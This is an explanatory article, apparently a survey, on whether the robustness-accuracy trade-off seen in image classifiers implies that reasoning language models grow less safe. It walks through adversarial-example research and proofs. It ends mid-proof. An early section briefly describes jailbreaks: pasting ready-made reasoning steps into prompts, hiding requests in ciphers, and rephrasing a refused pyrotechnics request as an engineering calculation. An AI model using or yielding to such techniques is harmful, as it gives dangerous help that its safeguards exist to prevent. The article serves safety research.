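# Does the robustness-accuracy trade-off predict that AI models become less safe as they reason better?

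## What is the claim that better reasoning costs safety, and where does it come from?

The robustness-accuracy trade-off is a finding from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for example, "dog" or "truck". Training a classifier to withstand images that an adversary has altered often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, and some theorists hold that in certain tasks no training method can avoid this loss. Since 2025 researchers have reported something similar in language models. Models trained to reason in writing before they answer solve harder problems, but in many tests they refuse fewer harmful requests. Some papers treat the two findings as one phenomenon.

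The cause of the trade-off matters to anyone who builds or regulates AI models. If the task itself imposes it, every gain in reasoning reduces safety, and developers can only choose how much of each they want. If it comes from the way developers currently train their models, somebody can fix the loss of safety. Image classifiers are the place to start because researchers who studied them defined the terms and did the mathematics.

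### Adversarial examples and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a well-known classifier change its label for a photograph by adding a pattern about as faint as the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

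Their explanation starts with a model that scores an image by multiplying each of its $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An adversary who may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can shift every pixel by that amount in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average size $m$, this moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. Because images have many pixels, these small changes can add up to a large change in the score. The three argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them, with the gradient of the network's error in place of the weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method made one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, though the changes there were larger, up to a quarter of the range from black to white.

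Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an adversary has altered them within set limits. Those limits define the perturbation set, written $\Delta$; in image work it usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the two corresponding training goals side by side. Ordinary training aims at a low expected loss,

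$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,L_\theta(x,y)\,\big],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $L_\theta$ a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse; $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the inputs and labels that the task produces. Robust training aims at a low worst-case loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\,\big].$$

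The only addition is the maximum. Before anyone counts the loss, an adversary picks the most damaging alteration $\delta$ that the perturbation set allows.

Adversarial training tries to minimise this second quantity. The method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) repeats two steps. First, an attack algorithm alters a training image in several small steps that raise the loss, staying within $\Delta$. Then the training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ so that the network does better on the altered image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, standard accuracy fell to 87.3%, and robust accuracy against a 20-step attack was 45.8%, a level of robustness that Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory".

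One explanation for the lost accuracy is that adversarial training steers the network away from some features that help it predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$ is positive, which means that the number tends to point towards the right label. A feature is robust if this still holds after the adversary has changed the input, so that $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)]$ is also positive. A non-robust feature predicts the right label on ordinary inputs, but the adversary can reverse it. Ordinary training uses both kinds because both lower the loss, while adversarial training discourages the network from using the non-robust ones.

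That account does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class it calls adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than useful patterns in the data, so fixing them need not reduce accuracy.

### How a language model learns to refuse, and to reason

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests after its main training on text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked examples. To produce these examples, a model receives a prompt and a written safety policy, then generates reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out the unsafe examples. The policy is removed from the prompts in the remaining examples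 before training, so the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own outputs according to whether it refused when it should have.

The result is brittle. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It refused the one that stated the aim plainly and fully answered the one phrased as an engineering calculation. Their newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the request. Two grading models score safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product $h\cdot s$, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is, and an unhelpful refusal earns little.

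A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports no obvious difference in structure between these models and ordinary chat models. Any difference in safety between them must therefore come from the training or from the written steps.

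The training can take several forms. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model on questions whose answers a program can check. They rewarded correct final answers and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer during training. The reward did not take harm into account, but for the released model, R1, the company DeepSeek added a later stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another method, which needs less compute, is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which are solutions written out step by step. When a stronger model supplies the traces, researchers call this distillation, and DeepSeek used it to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models.

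A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developers trained it to refuse. A model's ability to reason gives attackers new ways to jailbreak it. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker pastes ready-made reasoning steps into the prompt, and the model skips the step where it would have evaluated the request. Other attackers hide the request in a cipher that only a fairly capable model can decode.

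### How researchers score safety

Researchers usually measure safety by sending harmful prompts to a model and having a judge, normally another model, grade the answers. The unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests in which the judge finds real help. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden output. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of the unsafe rate called the "harmful score", based on a moderation model's labels of each model's answers to 1,000 questions from the BeaverTails dataset.

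Such numbers deserve some suspicion. Huang and colleagues illustrate a harmful answer with a reasoning model that translates an English swear word into Spanish after several hundred words of deliberation. Few people would worry about that answer. After one kind of safety training, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong, and it is unclear whether the training made it safer or just worse at Spanish.

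More careful scoring has the same ambiguity. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced an automated judge because existing ones greatly overstated how well jailbreaks work; prompts that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers less capable. The judge is instructed to decide whether the model refused, then rate how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5 (the instructions are reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026). The score combines willingness to help with ability to help, so a model that refuses as often as before but reasons better can be scored as less safe only because its answers have improved.

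Whether to count that as a safety loss depends on the purpose. Someone worried about misuse should count it, but someone who wants to know whether reasoning training weakens refusal should not. Guo and colleagues count it, warning that R1's stronger reasoning makes the dangerous plans it gives when jailbroken more workable. The choice of evaluator also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that it can change the conclusion about whether an attack succeeded.

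Safety evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) therefore evaluates attack success and over-refusal together. It reports that existing training-based defences shift models towards over-refusal without making them deliberate more.

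### Two directions

"Better reasoning costs safety" can mean that a model becomes less safe when developers train it to reason. It can also mean the reverse, that a reasoning model becomes worse at reasoning when developers train it to be safe. Researchers call the second effect the safety tax or, in an older and broader term, the alignment tax.

There is evidence for both claims. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, collects findings that distilled reasoning models refuse harmful requests less often than the models they started from. In a single pipeline, Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training reduced safety and that the safety training that followed reduced reasoning ability. They wrote that the trade-off seems "unavoidable" with that order of training, which leaves open what a different order would do. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning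 Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes the same two effects and also reports that distilled DeepSeek-R1 models were far safer with the written reasoning switched off. The weights were the same in both conditions, so at least part of the safety loss arises when the model reasons, and the model has not permanently lost all of what it had learned about refusing.

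If reasoning training makes a model less safe, it does not follow that safety training makes it reason worse (the "safety tax"), or vice versa. Fine-tuning on narrow data can damage abilities that a model already had, whatever the data is about. Such damage could cause both effects even if reasoning and safety do not themselves conflict.

In the usual experiment with image classifiers, researchers train for robustness and accuracy falls, which corresponds to the safety tax. Tsipras and colleagues proved a stronger result for an artificial task they constructed, where any highly accurate classifier has limited robust accuracy, however it was trained. Such a limit would produce losses in both directions, with training for accuracy also reducing robustness.

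### The link in the literature

Wang and colleagues explicitly trace the trade-off between general performance and safety back to the adversarial training of convolutional networks, a type of neural network common in image recognition. That training made the networks more robust but less accurate at classification. In a footnote, they concede that they "slightly abuse" the word "safety" by using it to include defence against adversarial noise. They also build the trade-off into their definition of the safety tax, under which fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance".

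The 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite as the origin of the trade-off, found no loss of accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% after the researchers enlarged the network and changed the rule for when to stop training. Error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues did describe a trade-off, but it was between models that are easy to train and models that resist attack, and they thought better optimisation methods might one day avoid it.

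Evidence that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy came later, from the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues among others. Tsipras and colleagues then showed how the conflicting results could fit together. Adversarial training can raise standard accuracy when training images are scarce, an effect they saw most clearly on MNIST, but it lowers standard accuracy when there are enough images. The earlier trade-off that the survey refers to is therefore documented, though not in the paper it cites, but this does not show that the safety tax derives from it in any way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, is more cautious about alignment taxes. It treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, but not as a reason to assume an unavoidable loss.

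### Three readings of "trade-off"

Much of the disagreement turns on what people mean by the word, and a single measured loss can be a mixture of the following.

If the training recipe causes a trade-off, changing the training data or objective removes it without much more computation. A controlled comparison can show this if two recipes start from the same model and use about the same amount of computation, but only one produces the loss. Several papers attribute the safety tax to the training recipe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) retained reasoning ability by changing the safety data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies another cause, which is training on text that the model did not produce. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports safety training that left performance on mathematics,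 coding and knowledge tasks intact.

If the trade-off comes from limited resources, it shrinks as data, model size or compute grows. Evidence for this would be a gap that narrows when the same training recipe is used at several scales. Mądry and colleagues found something similar. When they trained their smallest networks against a strong attack, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training made them accurate. Larger networks did not fail this way. If limited resources are the cause, a safety loss in a small open model is weak evidence about the largest models.

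A trade-off is inherent if the task itself imposes it, so that no model can avoid it, whatever its data, size or training. Tsipras and colleagues claim this for a task they constructed, where the trade-off persists even with infinite data. For a real task, the evidence would be either a loss that stops shrinking however much developers scale up or change the training method, or a proof whose assumptions the task meets.

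An inherent trade-off between reasoning and safety could exist even if a new model reasons better than its predecessor and is also safer. The predecessor may have fallen short of the best possible combination of the two, which left room to improve both. An inherent trade-off forces a choice only on models that have reached that limit, and developers whose models are far from it could improve both for years. Anyone who uses such a trade-off to predict that safety will fall therefore has to show that the limit exists and where it lies.

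## Why can an accurate classifier be forced to be fragile?

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues is short enough to follow in full. Their artificial task is to guess a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, from $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

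The number $x_1$ usually agrees with the label, with probability $p=0.95$ in Tsipras and colleagues' example. The other $d$ numbers are weak features. Each is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred a small distance $\eta$ above or below zero depending on the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The average of all 10,000 is far more informative, because the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items. The average follows the distribution $\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1/d)$, so its mean is still 0.03 away from zero, but its standard deviation is only 0.01. It has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of zero. A classifier that takes the sign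 of the average is therefore right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for a classifier that uses only $x_1$. The same calculation gives more than 99% accuracy whenever $\eta\ge 3/\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose an adversary can change every number by up to $\epsilon=2\eta$, which is 0.06 here. The adversary subtracts $2\eta y$ from each weak feature, moving the centre of its bell curve from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then have the same distribution they would have if the label were the opposite, so their average gives the wrong answer 99.87% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of $x_1$, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. Therefore $x_1$ is a robust feature and the average is a non-robust one.

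The result depends on how much the adversary may change the input. With a limit of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the adversary could only move the centre from 0.03 to 0.02, and the average would still be right 97.7% of the time.

### The ceiling on robust accuracy

No classifier can use the weak features on ordinary inputs and switch to $x_1$ when an adversary has interfered, because an attacked input can look exactly like an ordinary one. For example, an adversary can take an input with label $+1$ and $x_1=+1$ and shift its weak features to resemble those of a $-1$ input. The same feature values also occur without an adversary, when the label is $-1$ and $x_1$ happens to be wrong. The classifier receives only these values, so it must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer will be wrong in one of them.

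Counting these cases gives the ceiling on accuracy under attack. With $p=0.95$, $x_1$ is wrong and conflicts with the weak features on 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes mistakes on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow $x_1$ in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, $x_1$ is right and conflicts with the weak features on 95% of inputs. The classifier still follows $x_1$ in at most a fifth of the conflicts, so it is right on at most 19% of inputs.

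The theorem covers any $p$ from one half up to, but not including, 1. A classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an adversary with $\epsilon\ge 2\eta$. (Here $\delta$ is a share of errors, whereas in the training formulas it stood for an alteration.) The full proof also allows for a classifier that sometimes answers against both $x_1$ and the weak features. Let $a$ be the probability that it does so when they agree, and let $b$ be the probability that it follows $x_1$ when they conflict. On ordinary inputs they agree with probability $p$, so the share of errors is $pa+(1-p)b$, and this can be at most $\delta$. Under attack they conflict with probability $p$, and the classifier is right if it follows $x_1$. With probability $1-p$ they agree on the wrong label, and the classifier is right only if it answers against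 both. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

$$pb+(1-p)a\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)b+pa\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The first inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half, which makes $1-p$ no larger than $p^2/(1-p)$.

For $p=0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which is exactly the ceiling on robust accuracy. Each further point of standard accuracy lowers that ceiling by 19 points, so robust accuracy can be at most 76% when standard accuracy is 96%, and at most 19% when it is 99%. The factor changes with $p$, but for any $p$ below 1 the ceiling falls to zero as standard accuracy approaches 100%.

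### Why more data does not help

The theorem applies to every classifier, including one designed with complete knowledge of the distribution. No classifier for this task has both 99% standard accuracy and 99% robust accuracy, so even infinite training data would not produce one. Tsipras and colleagues contrast this with a task studied by Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning but the conflict disappears with infinite data.

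Training determines where under the ceiling a classifier ends up. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers trained as support vector machines, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum, when $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ is at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the worst-case loss, as adversarial training does, gives $p$ for both. After the adversary's shift, each weak feature indicates the wrong class on average, so any weight on it raises the worst-case loss, and adversarial training sets all those weights to zero.

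Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict is unavoidable in their task because they assume that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. One may object that people recognise photographs accurately and faint pixel changes do not fool them, so such a classifier seems to exist for real images. Tsipras and colleagues reply first that people score below the best models on some image benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. Second, even where a perfect classifier exists, current models may owe part of their accuracy to non-robust features and would lose that part under adversarial training. The second reply is plausible, but in that case the trade-off is not inherent, because a better training method could find the perfect classifier.

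Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s showed the same pattern in real data. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the adversary's strength. Ordinary training without the weakly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did, so at least in this small problem, removing features from the data could replace adversarial training.

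### Taking non-robust features out of photographs

Ilyas and colleagues tried the same thing with colour photographs, where single pixels are too crude a unit. Their definitions of useful, robust and non-robust features, given earlier, also let us compare how strong features are. They scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, so the size of $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$ measures how useful it is. In the artificial task with 10,000 weak features, their scaled average has a usefulness of about 0.95, slightly more than the 0.90 of $x_1$. After the adversary changes each number by 0.06, the value for the average falls to $-0.95$, while the value for $x_1$ is still 0.84.

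Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and treated the activations in its second-to-last layer as the features it uses. For each training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image, adjusted its pixels until the network's activations matched those of the training image, and gave the result the training image's label. The features the robust network uses should now match the label, while anything else in the picture is left over from the random starting image and is unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on this "robust dataset" without an adversary and tested it on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one to produce a "non-robust dataset". In these tests, $\epsilon$ limits the overall size of a change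 (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes) rather than the change to any one pixel.

| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\epsilon=0.25$ | Robust accuracy, $\epsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
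| Non-robust dataset | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

This shows that whether ordinary training produces a fragile network depends on the data. The network was trained in the usual way and still classified almost half of the altered images correctly at the smaller $\epsilon$. The control shows that rebuilding the images does not by itself create robustness. Ilyas and colleagues also got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the original, so the rebuilt images did not just encode the original network's weights.

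The protection is much weaker than adversarial training gives, though, and later tests made it look weaker still. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, on networks trained on such datasets. In one comparison, only about 12% of images were still classified correctly when the attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. A replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, against 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255 the robust dataset gave almost no protection, with 2.0% robust accuracy against 61.6% for adversarial training.

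### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The other main experiment was meant to show that non-robust features are useful in their own right. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a wrong target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

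In one version, they picked the target class at random for each image. In the other, they used a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one on the list, so that all the dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes of animal.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
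|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. With random targets, what a person sees in the picture is almost useless for predicting the label, so a network that could learn only from visible shapes would have learned little. Fixed targets are a harder test because the visible content is misleading. A network that learned from the shapes of dogs would assign them the wrong class and fail on correctly labelled dogs. The networks did much better than chance, so they must have learned something else that the alterations had put into the images and that also occurs in ordinary pictures of the target class.

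This is evidence against the view that adversarial alterations merely exploit accidents of one network or of its limited training data, because a new network could learn nothing about ordinary images from such accidents. When Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network to build the two datasets, accuracy dropped to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. In the fixed-target case, the new network had learned the visible shapes along with their wrong labels, and it gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% when an ordinary network made the alterations.

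*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* replicated the experiment on CIFAR-10, reporting 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The experiment also helps explain transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network fools another. If both networks learned the same non-robust features, a change that reverses those features should affect both. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that transferred adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that had learned most from the fixed-target images.

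### Leakage, copying and a loose definition

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), concerned the random targets. An attack that pushes an image towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen robust cat-like features, and a new network could learn from them. Goh tested this with a linear classifier restricted to ten features whose robustness he could verify mathematically. Trained on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features can account for a good part of the 63.3%, and perhaps for more than a linear classifier can detect. (Goh compares his figure with a total of 88%, which matches the result for Restricted ImageNet, not CIFAR-10.) On the fixed-target images the same test gave 6.8%, below chance.

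In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that leakage occurs and said they had designed the fixed targets partly to exclude it. Goh had also concluded that the fixed targets exclude leakage. The argument for non-robust features therefore depends mainly on the lower figures, 43.7% and 64.4%.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, proposed that the new network was copying the old one, whose predictions supplied the labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the results hold across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying the weights. It could be copying the features, but that is the same as their own hypothesis, because a network that copied useless features would do badly on ordinary images.

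The formal definition is easier to fault. Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although it contains no fragile information about the label. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but argued that such mixtures cannot explain their results. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part, so the robust part would still point to the original class, and a network trained on the fixed-target images would have learned the wrong labels. The experiments therefore support a narrower idea than the formal definition does, and both sides regarded finding a better definition as an open problem.

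### Adversarial examples that use no feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His attack searches for a change that makes one network misclassify an image as the target class while ten other networks, trained separately on the same data, still classify it correctly. It fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack (99.6%). The examples fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with these examples, the new network reached 2.5% accuracy on ordinary images.

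When he used the standard attack, which limits the change to each pixel, the network trained on fixed-target images gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time. It still learned something from the non-robust features, but it learned more from the visible shapes, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. So networks do not always rely mainly on non-robust features.

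Nakkiran added an example in which the data have no fragile pattern. The images are either all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white even if an adversary changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a neural network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The longer-trained network was fragile because it had memorised wrong labels, which did not make it more accurate on correctly labelled images.

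Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that such bugs exist. They had claimed that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, so fixing every bug would not remove all adversarial examples. The two positions are compatible, and the trade-off depends on how much of a network's fragility comes from bugs and how much comes from useful features.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how many successful attacks exploit a quirk of the attacked network, or "bug", rather than useful features. It measures how much each adversarial change affects four more copies of the network, trained from different random starting points. If their output hardly moves, the attack counts as a bug. By the most generous of three cut-offs, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network when the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255, 39.6%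 at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Useful features thus explain nearly all successful attacks at 8/255, the strength researchers most often test, but only a minority at 1/255.

In the same experiments, a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation also repaired some of the bugs. The method keeps a network's loss low when its weights change slightly, and earlier work had found that it adds some robustness without reducing standard accuracy. Here, it cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy at that strength from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 3/255, robust accuracy was still only 7.5%. The method did not make the network's features any harder to reverse.

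### Whether the features are real, and whether they are separate

Li and colleagues asked whether a pattern should count as a useful feature if only one kind of training can use it. The earlier experiments all used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. Li and colleagues also trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets using three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as related, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original images.

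On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four kinds of learning was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, they were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same architecture. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

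This weakens the claim that the fragile patterns are simply facts about the images. It weakens the account of the trade-off less, because a supervised classifier that gains accuracy from a shortcut will lose that accuracy when adversarial training removes the shortcut, whether or not a diffusion model could have used it. But the result suggests that the choice of learning method strongly influences which non-robust features a network relies on, so the size of the accuracy loss may also depend on that choice.

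Robust and non-robust features may also overlap. In the artificial task they are separate numbers, so one can delete the weak features without changing $x_1$. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that in photographs many non-robust features respond to small parts of the same patterns as robust features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on mislabelled images, so that only non-robust features were useful during training. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have scored no better than chance.

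On nine classes of ImageNet photographs, where chance is 11%, networks trained with random targets scored 24% to 31%, and those trained with fixed targets scored 22% to 24%. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the random-target networks scored 21% to 23%, but the fixed-target networks scored only 11% to 14%. The fixed-target networks are the better test because leakage cannot raise their scores. The ImageNet result is good evidence of overlap, but the CIFAR-10 result provides almost none.

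Overlap between robust and non-robust features would explain why training on the robust dataset protects a network so poorly. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* attributes the weakness to non-robust features that reappear. When a network trained on the robust dataset was used for another round of rebuilding images, the new images looked like those from an ordinary network. If a robust feature is partly made of non-robust ones, a dataset that contains it also contains them, and ordinary training can use them. Removing non-robust features from photographs would then be much less clean than setting 10,000 weights to zero.

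### A fragile classifier where a perfect one exists

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed an artificial task in which the two classes are clouds of points with the same shape and different centres. The most accurate classifier measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so a short step in a direction where the cloud is narrow counts as a large distance. The limit on the adversary's changes is the same in every direction. The more these two measures of distance differ, the more fragile the classifier is. For a given total spread, it is least fragile when the cloud is equally wide in every direction. Adversarial training blends the two measures, which makes the classifier less sensitive to the narrow directions even where they help to separate the classes, and so reduces its accuracy.

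They then conceded that this trade-off is not a general consequence of non-robust features. In "very similar settings", such features appear in the same way and yet a classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness exists. Their example has only two features. Many boundaries separate the two classes without error, and ordinary training finds one that uses both features, because both are predictive. A small change to an input can then move it across the boundary. Adversarial training finds a boundary that does not use the non-robust feature and classifies every point correctly, before and after the attack. Changing the training objective therefore removes the fragility with no loss of accuracy, because the robust feature in this example is enough to separate the classes. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, $x_1$ is wrong 5% of the time, and only the weak features can correct those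 errors.

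## Is the trade-off in image classifiers a fact about the data or about the training?

Photographs could resemble either of the two artificial tasks just compared. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, only fragile features can correct the robust feature's errors. If the same is true of photographs, the trade-off is a fact about the data. But if robust features are enough to classify photographs accurately, better training could remove the trade-off.

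### Eighteen networks and a line

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 well-known networks that sort the photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 classes. For each photograph that a network classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would make it give a particular wrong answer. A network that takes a larger change to fool is more robust. AlexNet, from 2012, was the most robust and classified only 56.9% of photographs correctly. NASNet, from 2017, was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and the easiest to fool. Between these two, the size $D$ of the smallest successful change fell with the logarithm of the error rate:

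$$D = 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}),$$

where $D$ is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, and each halving of the error rate takes off another 0.02.

Su and colleagues fitted this line to only six of the 18 networks, those that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. The other 12 lie below it. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones, was about as accurate as AlexNet (59.1%) but among the easiest to fool, so low accuracy does not by itself make a network robust. The line also cannot be a law. It reaches zero robustness at 88% accuracy, where the slightest change should fool a network, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists an ordinary ImageNet network with 91.0% accuracy.

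The networks also differ in more than accuracy. Su and colleagues found that a network's design mattered more for robustness than its size. Within one family of designs, the ResNets, deeper networks were more accurate and slightly more robust by this measure, the reverse of the overall trend. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to resist attacks. The comparison therefore supports a warning that designers who pursue accuracy alone may lose robustness, but it cannot show how much of each they could get by aiming for both.

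### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a dataset $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For images, the distance between two inputs is the difference at the pixel where they differ most. If a dataset is $r$-separated, a classifier exists that labels every input correctly, even when an adversary changes each pixel by less than $r$.

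The proof constructs the classifier. For each class $i$, define

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\ \text{class } i),$$

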